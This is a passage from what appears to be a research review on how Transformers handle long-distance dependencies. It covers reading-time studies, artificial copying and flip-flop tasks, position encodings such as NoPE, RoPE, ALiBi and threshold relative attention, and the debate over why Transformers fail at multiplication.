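| two clauses of the first kind | 14 ms | −1.54 ms | −3.20 ms |
| two clauses of the second kind | 63 ms | 0.41 ms | −0.89 ms |

The predicted effects were one to three orders of magnitude too small, and many had the wrong sign. The same was true for the smallest Mamba and an n-gram model. The comparison excludes GPT-2, because the stories gave no significant conversion rate for it, and the largest Pythia, for technical reasons.

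The size of the gap reflects the measure as much as the models. If each bit of surprisal added 3 ms to reading time, a delay of 93 ms would require 31 extra bits, which means a verb about two billion times less probable. No competent model would give an ordinary verb in a grammatical sentence such a low probability. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) finds that an internal quantity controlling how strongly each word updates Mamba's memory predicts reading times even after the regression accounts for GPT-2's surprisal. A model's surprisal may therefore miss processing difficulty that is reflected elsewhere in its computation.

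### Does a small cost mean that distance is easy?

The result counts against the view that distance within a sentence is especially hard for Transformers. If the model retained no information about the violinist after four or nine words, it should assign a main verb a lower probability, and its surprisal at "leaves" should rise. Its surprisal hardly rose, whereas people slowed down noticeably.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to the model, whereas people can take longer to read a word and still connect it correctly to earlier ones. On the nested clauses that Lakretz and colleagues used, people stayed above chance where GPT-2 fell below it, so a smaller rise in surprisal does not mean that a model is more accurate than people.

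To avoid attractors, Nusbaumer and colleagues gave the nouns between the subject and the verb the same number as the subject. A model that wrongly linked "leaves" to "conductor" would therefore still expect a singular verb, and the test would miss the error. The design tests whether the model expects a main verb at that point, but only weakly tests whether it has found the right subject.

The choice of models further limits the conclusion. GPT-2 and Pythia are years old, and the largest model in the study has 12 billion parameters. Transformers can differ on closely related sentences, so these results may not hold for current models. Results at a distance of nine words also give no evidence about dependencies that span thousands of tokens.

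### Transformers with a shorter memory

Several researchers have limited a Transformer's access to distant words to test whether it becomes more like a human reader. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) deleted all but the most recent words of each sentence before computing surprisal. For the largest GPT-2, the fit to English gaze times rose from 5.6 to 7.4 thousandths of a log-likelihood unit per word when the context was cut from the full sentence to a single preceding word. The gain was smaller for smaller models, and it also appeared in Japanese.

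This suggests that distant words affect GPT-2's predictions more than they affect readers' eye movements. Kuribayashi and colleagues caution that a short context also makes a model less confident, which could improve the fit to reading times for reasons unrelated to memory. They also examined words whose grammatical partners are far away, where a longer context should help most, but in English it gave no advantage.

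Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that reading times should follow simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. Readers usually spend less than 250 ms on a word, and their eyes must plan the move to the next one before the brain has fully worked the previous word into the sentence. Across three families of models, those whose predictions most resembled such word-pair statistics fit first-pass reading times best, with correlations above 0.96 between resemblance and fit. Michaelov and Levy accept that longer dependencies affect reading, but argue that the effect seldom shows in ordinary text because writers make it easy to follow.

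A gentler restriction is to favour recent words while leaving the whole context available. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, trained small two-layer Transformers with ALiBi, which penalises attention scores more as distance grows. Adding surprisal from a standard model with RoPE improved the log-likelihood of reading times by 2,149 in total. Surprisal from a model trained with ALiBi improved it by 2,553, but adding the penalty only after training lowered the gain to 2,088.

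The mixture of slopes mattered too. When every head had the same penalty, the best result was 2,288. In the mixed model, the heads with the steepest penalty gave the most attention to links between verbs and their subjects or objects, while a head with a gentler slope was relatively more important for links between pronouns and the nouns they refer to. The ALiBi model also predicted the next word better than the standard one, so its closer fit to human reading times may come from better predictions rather than more human-like forgetting.

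Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) trained Transformers with and without a memory that fades. The fading memory improved next-word prediction and scores on grammar tests but made the models worse at predicting reading times. The benefit of forgetting thus depends on how researchers build it in. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) warns that a memory limit cannot explain reading times if researchers adjusted it to match them, so the limit needs independent support from what psychologists know about memory.

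The advantage of short contexts also disappears when much longer contexts are tested. Kuribayashi and colleagues had compared only contexts within one sentence. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 with 1 to 1,023 tokens of context on four collections of English reading times. Below about 20 tokens, contexts of two to four tokens often fit the reading times best, consistent with the earlier work. Beyond that, the fit improved again and was best at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens.

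To find out why, they replaced repeated mentions of the same people and things with pronouns in the text given to the model, but kept the reading times of people who had read the original. This removed 20% to 40% of the advantage of long contexts, clearly more than a control change did. Human readers therefore use links across many sentences, and GPT-2 needs access to distant text to predict how they read.

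## Small models trained on artificial tasks at controlled distances

The models in the reading studies were trained on ordinary text, so they may fail on long-distance dependencies because their training data contained too few of them. Researchers can control this by training small Transformers from scratch on artificial sequences, usually strings of digits or letters. They choose which distances occur in training, keep the sequence length fixed, and test the model on distances they left out. They also choose how many competing candidates surround the correct answer. Because the symbols are random, a model cannot guess the answer from general knowledge, as it can with ordinary sentences.

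### Separating distance from length

Most earlier experiments with artificial sequences tested length generalisation, in which distance usually grows with the length of the sequence. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages*, trained small Transformers to recognise strings that consist of one sequence written twice, such as "abbabb". The repeated sequence had 1 to 11 letters in training, and the Transformers were right on 99.5% of new strings in that range. When it had 12 letters, their accuracy was 51.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while LSTMs reached 95.7%.

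Going from 11 letters to 12 lengthens the string from 22 letters to 24, so its last two letters occupy positions the model never saw in training. It also puts each letter 12 places from its copy instead of 11. The experiment does not show which change caused the collapse.

In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept the context at 256 tokens in training and testing and changed only the distance between a piece of text and the place where the model must reproduce it. Since the model has seen every position in training, a failure must come from the unfamiliar distance or from the tokens in between. Softmax dilution cannot explain a failure either, because the number of tokens in the context stays the same. The design also tests longer distances, which the sparse-dependency theorem of Golowich and colleagues leaves open.

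### Copying after a delay

Each sequence in this experiment is a stream of random numbers with control tokens in between. A token C tells the model to remember the ten numbers before it, and a second C tells it to write them out. With four numbers instead of ten, a sequence could look like this:

7 2 9 4 C R 1 8 3 C 7 2 9 4

R marks the start of random filler, which the model does not have to predict. The delay is the distance between the two Cs, here 5. In a second task, selective copying, the token S replaces C. The model then reproduces only the even numbers in their original order, here 2 and 4. This is harder because the distance back to the next number to copy depends on how many odd numbers the model has skipped.

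Nevermann and Gros trained Transformers with 8 layers and 8 heads on delays from 15 to 25, then measured accuracy separately at each delay from 1 to 120. All the models did well at the delays from training. Outside that range NoPE did best, followed by ALiBi and then RoPE. Kazemnejad and colleagues had also found NoPE ahead of the other two in tests of length generalisation. The result for RoPE is surprising because no rotation was new to the model, which had computed attention scores during training between tokens at every distance the window allows. But it had not learned to copy across most of those distances.

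The model could copy correctly at any delay by finding the earlier C, working out how many numbers it has already copied, and counting back from there. Nevermann and Gros suspect that the difficulty is resolving the distance between the current position and the earlier C.

NoPE's lead depends on the size of the model. When Nevermann and Gros trained smaller Transformers on delays of 0 to 10, NoPE fell behind both other encodings, and the smallest models had trouble even at those delays. For each setting, they report only the best of five training runs, chosen by total accuracy over the tested delays. The curves therefore show what an encoding can achieve and may overstate average performance, though Nevermann and Gros describe the differences between runs as minor.

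A longer delay also adds some interference. With about 128 possible numbers, a given source number has roughly a one in eight chance of reappearing in the filler at a delay of 20, and a one in two chance at a delay of 100. These repeats would hurt a model that finds its place by searching for the number it has just written.

### More training distances and a second task

If long links are hard because they are rare, training on a wider range of delays should help. Nevermann and Gros trained models on delays from 0 up to a maximum of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50. The wider the range, the further beyond it the models could copy. To measure the benefit relative to the training range, they added up the accuracies at all delays beyond the maximum and divided by the sum for the delays within it:

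$$P = \frac{\sum_{d > d_{\max}} \text{accuracy}(d)}{\sum_{d \le d_{\max}} \text{accuracy}(d)}$$

Suppose that training on distances up to 10 gave a sum of 8 outside the training range and 10 inside it, while training up to 50 gave 20 and 50. The outside sum would have grown, but *P*, the ratio of the two, would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. The real results followed this pattern, with each added training distance helping less than the one before. A model that had learned the general procedure would copy at any delay, so the gradual extension suggests that these models learned something closer to a set of particular distances.

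Training on both tasks at once gave mixed results. In one experiment, models trained on plain copying at delays of 15 to 25 and selective copying at delays of 25 to 35. With RoPE, adding the second task mostly made accuracy fall faster outside the training range. With NoPE and ALiBi, it mostly improved accuracy at delays moderately outside the range and reduced it at larger ones.

Nevermann and Gros then moved selective copying out to delays of 45 to 55. Models with NoPE and ALiBi became better at plain copying around those delays, although they had not been trained on plain copying there. Training on plain copying did not improve selective copying in the same way. Performance on both tasks fell around delays of 15 to 25, where the models had been trained on plain copying. RoPE models improved little from the second task, but they did not get worse at the delays used in training.

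Nevermann and Gros suggest that skills may transfer more easily from a complex task to a simple one. They considered whether the joint models had seen fewer examples of each task, but they would expect this to lower accuracy at all delays, not just some.

### Flip-flop strings

In delayed copying, the model usually has one marked source to find. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, designed a task in which it must also choose between competing sources. A flip-flop is a device that stores a single bit, and a flip-flop string is a record of what happens to that bit. The string consists of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. The letter w writes the bit to memory, i means ignore, and r reads the memory, so the bit after r must equal the bit after the most recent w:

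w 0 i 1 i 0 w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1

The last write is "w 1", so the model should predict 1 after r. The bits after i are distractions. The first write, "w 0", looks as relevant as the second and is the wrong one to use only because it came earlier. The lamp puzzle in the theory of length generalisation has the same structure, since its answer depends only on the last switch.

The training strings have 512 symbols, or 256 instructions. Of these instructions, 80% are ignore instructions (i), and the rest are split equally between reads and writes. Liu and colleagues also tested the models on sparse and dense strings of the same length. Sparse strings contain more ignore instructions, which puts reads further from their writes. Dense strings contain far fewer, so the model has to pick the right write from among many. The averages in the table are calculated from the instruction probabilities.

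| Strings | Share of ignore instructions | Writes per string | Instructions from a read back to its write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 26 | 10 |
| Sparse test | 98% | 3 to 4 | about 70 |
| Dense test | 10% | 115 | about 2 |

Long gaps do occur in the training strings, but fewer than one read in a thousand is 70 or more instructions from its write.

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 Transformers with varied designs. The models could appear to learn the ordinary strings perfectly, yet they made scattered errors on the sparse and dense ones. The number of errors varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting values. A short memory cannot fully explain the errors, because they also occurred on dense strings, where the relevant write is usually only a few symbols away. A single-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as many examples made no errors in any of 100 runs.

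Including sparse and dense strings in the training data reduced the Transformers' errors the most, far more than using larger models or training for longer. With them, Liu and colleagues found no errors in 6 of 25 runs. This fits Hill's argument that Transformers handle long-distance dependencies poorly because such dependencies are rare. But the LSTMs performed well despite the same rarity, so the architecture matters too.

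### Distance and interference are separate failures

Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, ran the two tests on small Transformers with nine ways of handling position. Each model had four layers, and the scores are averages over four runs. All nine reached 100% on ordinary strings.

| Method | How it handles position | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | no encoding | 99.97% | 0.15% |
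| Learned encoding | one vector per position | 90.6% | 27.4% |
| Relative encoding | a learned bonus or penalty per distance | 70.5% | 41.2% |
| RoPE | rotation | 72.8% | 100% |
| Label encoding | random position numbers in rising order | 86.9% | 12.6% |
| Differential Transformer | RoPE, plus extra heads that reduce noise | 77.8% | 100% |
| Forgetting Transformer | a learned decay with distance | 93.4% | 100% |
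| CoPE | positions that depend on the content | 95.1% | 100% |
| Threshold relative attention | distance over relevant tokens only | 100% | 100% |

NoPE almost never failed on sparse strings and almost always failed on dense ones, while RoPE was perfect on dense strings and failed on more than a quarter of the sparse ones. Neither encoding did better on both tests, which suggests that distance and interference cause different kinds of failure. RoPE picks out the latest of many writes but loses distant ones, and NoPE finds a distant write but cannot reliably identify the latest of many.

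The score of 0.15% exaggerates the failure because Opper and colleagues count a string as correct only if the model gets every read right, and a dense string contains about 115 reads. If errors were independent, a model that got 94.5% of reads right would pass only 0.15% of the strings. A sparse string has three or four reads, so on the same assumption RoPE's 72.8% corresponds to roughly 91% of reads. The two error rates per read may therefore be similar. Scores are comparable only within a column.

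NoPE's trouble with dense strings is consistent with the model inferring positions from attention weights, which barely change late in a string. For example, the first token's weight is 1/400 at position 400 and 1/402 at position 402, a difference of about 0.00001, so the order of two neighbouring writes is hard to recover. In sparse strings the writes are usually far apart and easier to order. Opper and colleagues suggest a related cause, that the model measures position from a reference token and that many possible reference tokens close together disrupt the count.

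NoPE therefore generalises best when distance increases, but not when interference does. Delayed copying resembles the sparse test because the model must find a distant source that has few serious competitors.

Long runs of the same token are another weak point. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that NoPE models cannot track the length of such runs beyond some point. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so repeatedly adding the same small amount to a growing sum eventually has no effect, just as 1,000 + 1 stays 1,000 when rounded to three significant digits. After that, another "a" doesn't change the model's prediction, so a model copying a long row of "a"s has no signal to stop. The proof also covers one implementation of ALiBi.

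However, with *p* bits of precision and *D* layers, the proof of this guarantee for NoPE requires a run of up to *D* × 2<sup>*p*</sup> tokens, which is 262,144 for 4 layers and 16 bits. The proof therefore cannot by itself explain errors on much shorter strings, which Guo and colleagues also saw with RoPE.

Guo and colleagues' own solution encodes each token's distance from the start of the source string, or from the start of the copy once copying has begun, as the remainders left when that distance is divided by several prime numbers. A distance of 100, for example, leaves remainders of 0, 2, 1 and 9 when divided by 5, 7, 11 and 13, and no other distance below 5,005 (the product of the four primes) leaves the same remainders. Models trained with this scheme copied almost perfectly up to about that length, well beyond their training range. On random and moderately repetitive strings, their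 accuracy dropped sharply just after it.

A wider comparison also found that the best encoding depends on the operation the task requires. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained models of three sizes with nine encodings on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. Sine and cosine encodings worked for looking up an item by its number in a list. Relative encodings worked for finding the symbol that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. For checking nested brackets of unlimited depth, only NoPE worked, and only in one of five runs at one model size. These are tests of length generalisation, so they do not isolate the effect of distance.

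### Counting distance only over relevant tokens

Standard attention adjusts for a key's position independently of how well the key's content matches the query. Opper and colleagues see this as the source of both flip-flop failures. To answer a read, the model must find the most recent write, so position should matter only after the model has set aside the tokens that aren't writes. Their method, threshold relative attention, does this in three steps.

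The method starts from the usual scores between queries and keys and drops every key whose score is zero or negative. The example below uses the short input w 0, i 1, w 1, i 0, r, treats each instruction and its bit as one token, and assumes that only the writes score above zero. In the left-hand matrix, each row is a query and each column is a key. A 1 marks a key that remains, and a dot marks a key that the method drops or that comes later in the text.

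$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ 1 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ 1 & \cdot & 1 & \cdot & \cdot \\ 1 & \cdot & 1 & \cdot & \cdot \\ 1 & \cdot & 1 & \cdot & \cdot \end{pmatrix} \qquad \bar{D} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ 1 & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot & \cdot \\ 2 & \cdot & 1 & \cdot & \cdot \\ 2 & \cdot & 1 & \cdot & \cdot \\ 2 & \cdot & 1 & \cdot & \cdot \end{pmatrix}$$

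Next, the method counts the remaining keys in each row from right to left, which gives the right-hand matrix. In the last row, the read at position 5 keeps the writes at positions 1 and 3. The write at position 3 gets distance 1, and the write at position 1 gets distance 2, although its ordinary distance is 4.

Finally, a decay favours the nearer keys. The model computes a number δ between 0 and 1 from the vector at the query's position, and the attention weight of a remaining key with score *s* is proportional to

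$$e^{s_{ij}} \cdot \delta_i^{\,\bar{D}_{ij}}$$

A small δ gives a strong preference for the most recent relevant key, and a δ close to 1 gives almost none.

Suppose a read has two matching writes, 100 and 110 positions back, with equal scores and only ignored tokens elsewhere. Threshold relative attention gives them distances 1 and 2. With a decay factor δ of 0.01, the more recent write receives 99% of the weight, and adding a thousand more ignore instructions would not change this. If the decay used ordinary distance, δ = 0.01 would multiply the recent write's weight by 10<sup>−200</sup>, and nearby irrelevant tokens would outweigh it. With δ = 0.99, its weight would be multiplied by about 0.37, but it would receive only about 10% more weight than the older write.

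Opper and colleagues observed this compromise in a small Forgetting Transformer, which applies its decay to ordinary distance. It favoured recent tokens much less strongly than a model with threshold relative attention did, and unlike that model, it failed to generalise.

They also trained the models on two tasks with inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 300. In the copy task, the strings use only ten different symbols, so the model needs several preceding symbols to find its place. In the induction task, a series of different symbols is followed by a repeat of one of them, and the model must give the symbol that followed it the first time.

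| Method | Copy, 50–100 | Copy, 100–200 | Copy, 200–300 | Induction, 50–100 | Induction, 200–300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 12.4% | 0% | 0% | 13.4% | 0% |
| RoPE | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 7.9% | 0% |
| CoPE | 86.5% | 40.9% | 2.1% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 97.7% | 66.0% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Threshold relative attention | 100% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100% | 99.3% |

Both tasks lengthen the sequence and the distance together, so the gain could come from dropping irrelevant keys, which reduces softmax dilution, or from the new way of counting distance, which keeps distances close to those seen in training.

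The preference for recent tokens slightly reduces accuracy when a model must retrieve an earlier one. In a further test, the models had to find the symbol next to either the first or the last occurrence of a trigger symbol, in strings up to ten times longer than in training. Threshold relative attention scored 95.6% for the symbol after the first occurrence, slightly behind RoPE at 99.3% and CoPE at 100%. For the symbol after the last occurrence, it scored almost 100%, while RoPE scored 38%.

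The advantage of threshold relative attention is harder to see in ordinary language. Opper and colleagues trained models with about 100 million parameters on 128-token passages of Wikipedia. On test passages of the same length, threshold relative attention had a perplexity of 30.0, against 30.1 for RoPE and 29.5 for the Differential Transformer. When they extended the window to 4,096 tokens, its perplexity improved slightly, while most other methods quickly got worse. The Forgetting Transformer did almost as well. These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment does not show whether threshold relative attention would still help a large model trained on long contexts from the start.

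### Word order and nested phrases

Flip-flop strings look nothing like language. Two other studies used artificial sentences, which give up some control over distance but contain recognisable grammar.

In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) built 96 artificial languages that share a vocabulary of mostly English words and differ only in word order, such as whether the verb comes before or after its object. They trained Transformers, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks on sentences of 3 to 8 words and tested them on sentences of up to 20 words.

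Within the training lengths, word order made little difference. The LSTMs' average perplexity was between 38 and 39 for all six orders of subject, verb and object. On longer sentences, of 11 to 20 words, it was 132 for subject–object–verb, the most common order among the world's languages, and 206 for object–verb–subject, one of the rarest. Across the 96 languages, more common word orders tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.43 for the simple recurrent networks and −0.33 for the LSTMs. For Transformers, the correlation was clear on short sentences (−0.28) but weaker on longer ones.

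El-Naggar and colleagues infer that limits on working memory may have shaped human word orders, since recurrent networks have such limits and Transformers do not. Their study is weaker evidence about distance, because they made the longest sentences by joining shorter ones or inserting one into another. A 20-word sentence may therefore contain more short links rather than longer ones. The artificial languages also lack subject–verb agreement, the dependency for which sentence tests provide the most evidence.

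*Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (Kumon, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2024) tested nesting through translation from English to Japanese. The training sentences contained phrases nested to depths of 1, 2 and 4, and the test sentences had depths of 3, 5 and 6. "The box beside a table beside a tree beside a house", for instance, has a depth of 3. To rule out length as an explanation, Kumon and colleagues also joined training sentences together until some were longer than any test sentence. They compared two models trained on these sentences, a Transformer that started from scratch and Llama 2, which Meta had already trained on large amounts of text.

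| Nested structure | Transformer, depth 3 | Transformer, depths 5 and 6 | Llama 2, depth 3 | Llama 2, depths 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "said that he thought that …" | 79.8% | 6.2% | 97.4% | 82.0% |
| "beside a table beside a tree …" | 71.5% | 10.5% | 95.8% | 81.8% |
| "the cup that the guy that Ava knew broke" | 73.3% | 11.7% | 96.0% | 75.9% |
| "the big square new red bag" | 99.2% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

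When the small Transformer made a mistake, it usually skipped one level. For example, it left out the table when translating the phrase about the box. Kumon and colleagues attribute this to long-distance dependencies that did not appear in the training data. That explanation fits depths 5 and 6 better than depth 3, because the training sentences at depth 4 contained longer dependencies than depth 3 requires.

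Japanese keeps English adjectives in the same order, and the model translated even six of them almost without error, which suggests that depth alone was not the obstacle. Phrases such as "beside a table" move in front of the noun in Japanese, which reverses the whole chain. The distance between an English word and its translation then depends on the depth, so a new depth requires new combinations of distances even when no single distance is longer than before.

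### What small models cannot show about large ones

Llama 2 did far better than the small Transformer at depths 5 and 6, but it may have seen sentences that deep in its earlier training. The same uncertainty arises whenever these results are applied to large models. A large language model trains on text with links of every length that fits its context window, so few distances are new to it, though many are rare. Distances left out of training are therefore a harder test than most large models face. Nevermann and Gros write that researchers will ultimately have to test distance generalisation in pretrained models.

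Altabaa and colleagues compared small Transformers with five large language models on the same set of tasks, and neither group was better on all of them. The small models learned to decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros and to look up an item by its number in a list, at every size tested. The large models, answering without intermediate reasoning, did this only for short inputs. But the large models could tell whether two points in a network are directly connected, which the small models failed to learn when trained only on final answers. When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size. A small model's failure on a task therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a large model can solve it by reasoning.

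Interference carries over to frontier models. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to copy strings exactly. In one test, every string had 1,000 symbols and repeated a short block, with random changes to some symbols. The fewer the changes, the more alike the parts of the string became, and the more often the models made mistakes. Because the strings were all the same length, each symbol was about equally far from its copy, so distance cannot explain the additional mistakes. Wen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, specifically on copying, and it still made such errors.

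Wen and colleagues' remedy, which came from small models, is a position encoding that gives each token a row and a column number and starts a new row at every line break. A copied symbol can then be in the same column as its source, or a fixed number of columns away, however long the string is. One-layer models with this encoding copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those in their training data. The encoding still outperformed RoPE when Wen and colleagues pretrained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and then trained them further on copying.

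## The dispute over why Transformers fail at multiplication

Researchers disagree about whether long-distance dependencies explain why Transformers struggle with multiplication. The distance in these problems follows from the arithmetic, rather than being set by the experimenter as it is in delayed copying and flip-flop strings. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most recent models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any steps, but that even the leading models fail at five-digit ones. One group attributes such failures to long-range dependencies between the digits. A critic replies that these dependencies arise only because researchers write the problem as a line of digits.

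### A carry that travels three places

In binary, 5 is 101 and 7 is 111. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the products that share a place value. The table lists the places from smallest to largest, which is the direction carries move.

| Place value | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the digit products | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
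| Carry received | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit of the answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When 5 × 7 is multiplied in binary (101 × 111), the products in the 4s column add up to 2, which leaves 0 there and carries 1 to the 8s column. With the carry, the 8s column also adds up to 2, and so does the 16s column, so the last carry becomes the top digit of the answer, 100011 (35). That digit therefore depends on a sum three columns earlier. If the lowest digit of 5 is changed, giving 4, the 4s column adds up to only 1 and no carry starts. The top digit is then 0, since 4 × 7 is 28, or 011100.

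Decimal multiplication works the same way. If *a* and *b* are the two numbers, with places counted from 0 at the units, the answer digit *c*<sub>k</sub> and the carry *r*<sub>k</sub> both follow from a running total *t*<sub>k</sub>:

$$t_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad c_k = t_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor t_k / 10 \rfloor$$

When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit of the answer (counting from the units) depends on 10 digit products and the seventh on all 16. The running total contains all the information from earlier columns needed to compute the next one.

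### A model that stops learning

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a Transformer with two layers and four heads per layer to multiply four-digit numbers, written with the units first. After ordinary training on 80,800 problems and their answers, the model got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It did no better on the problems it had trained on, so the cause cannot be overfitting, which Zimerman and Wolf blamed for poor results on the Long Range Arena. A model with 12 layers did no better.

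The same small model reached 100% accuracy when trained with implicit chain of thought, a method introduced in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024). A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. Training then removes the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, until the model goes straight from the problem to the answer. A GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters trained this way multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. With ordinary training, the same GPT-2 model reached 29% on four-digit numbers and 1% on five-digit numbers.

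Bai and colleagues examined how their successful model computes the third digit of the answer, which depends on the products *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>0</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>, plus the carry. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number, and the vector at the current position stores the pair. For example, the vector at *b*<sub>0</sub> stores the pair *a*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>0</sub>, and the vector at *b*<sub>2</sub> stores the other two pairs. When the model writes the third digit, heads in the second layer attend to those positions and retrieve the products. The positions in between relay this information, much like the words between subject and verb in the French agreement sentences.

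The ordinarily trained model lacks this structure. When Bai and colleagues swapped single digits of the problem, the scores for the middle answer digits did not respond to the earlier digits as the arithmetic requires. A linear probe recovered the running total *t*<sub>k</sub> much less accurately from this model than from the successful one. During training, the model learned the two lowest digits and the top digit first, and then the third. The error on the remaining four levelled off and did not fall further, although by then only those digits still produced a training signal.

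Bai and colleagues then fixed ordinary training without using written steps. They attached a linear readout to two heads in the second layer and added an auxiliary loss that penalizes errors in predicting *t*<sub>k</sub> at each answer digit. The two-layer model reached 99% accuracy, so weights that solve the task exist, but training on answers alone did not find them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the fix requires knowing in advance which intermediate value the model needs.

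Ordinary training does not always fail this badly. In Deng and colleagues' comparison, a two-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on arithmetic multiplied four-digit numbers with 95% accuracy and five-digit numbers with 90% accuracy, without writing out intermediate steps.

### Few tokens apart, but many to combine

Distance in tokens probably did not cause the failure. A four-digit problem and its answer take up about two dozen characters, a span that Transformers handle easily in other tasks. The failing model also did not learn the digits in order of distance. In the units-first format, the top digit of the answer comes last, furthest from the two numbers, yet the model learned it early. That digit is easy to guess from the leading digits of the two numbers. For example, 8331 × 5015 is 41,779,965, and the product of any number in the 8000s and any number in the 5000s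 starts with 4 or 5. The middle digits have no such shortcut. The auxiliary loss also did not change the distance between tokens.

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) even improved accuracy by moving the digits further apart. They trained six-layer Transformers on a million four-digit problems without written steps. Putting a space between neighbouring digits raised accuracy from 1% to 89%, although it roughly doubled the distances. Two further runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%, but they ran the format without spaces only once. They suggest that each space gives the model a position used only to compute the next digit, but they have not tested this. The models again learned the two middle digits last, and the remaining errors were almost always off by one, as a slightly wrong carry would produce.

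"Long-range" in Bai and colleagues' diagnosis thus refers more to how many scattered digits a result depends on than to how far apart those digits are. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that gradient descent on final answers may fail to find a computation that combines many tokens.

### A grid on which every step is local

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) rejects the diagnosis altogether. Wei arranges the products of two *n*-digit binary numbers in a grid, where the cell in row *i* and column *j* holds *a*<sub>i</sub> × *b*<sub>j</sub>, and adds *n* empty rows below to make room for carries. At each step, every product outside the first column moves one row down and one column to the left, so products with the same place value end up in the same cell of the first column. Meanwhile, each cell in that column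 keeps the remainder of its total after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below.

For 5 × 7, the first column changes as follows:

| Step | 1s | 2s | 4s | 8s | 16s | 32s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column sums 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 appear at step 2. The carry then moves one place per step until the column reads 35. No cell needs information beyond its immediate neighbours.

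Wei trained a neural cellular automaton to carry out these steps. This 321-parameter network repeatedly updates every cell by the same rule, using the 3 × 3 block around it. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, the longest of which took 4,106 steps. Wei calls a property such as long-range dependency a mirage if it disappears under another combination of representation and architecture whose rule is simpler and generalises better. The long-range dependency in multiplication meets this definition.

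### What the grid supplies in advance

The grid already contains the product of every digit of one number with every digit of the other, however far apart they are, so Wei's network only has to add these products. The attention heads in Bai and colleagues' successful model had to learn to collect the digit pairs.

The training also differs. Wei's network learned from the correct next state of randomly chosen intermediate grids, while the failing Transformer was trained only on answers. Bai and colleagues' Transformer also succeeded once its training included intermediate results. Another difference is that the automaton needs more steps for longer inputs, while a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. Wei notes that the automaton needs on the order of *n*³ operations, more than a Transformer's *n*².

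A ready-made grid and correct intermediate states make multiplication easier to learn, but they are not essential, because an older model generalised without them. The Neural GPU, from Kaiser and Sutskever's *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), received the two numbers as a line of bits and learned from answers alone. After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, it multiplied numbers of 2,000 bits without error, although Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 versions for each result and usually only a few generalised that far. Like the newer model, it applies a local rule as many times as the input has symbols, so the advantage the two models share is a number of steps that grows with the input.

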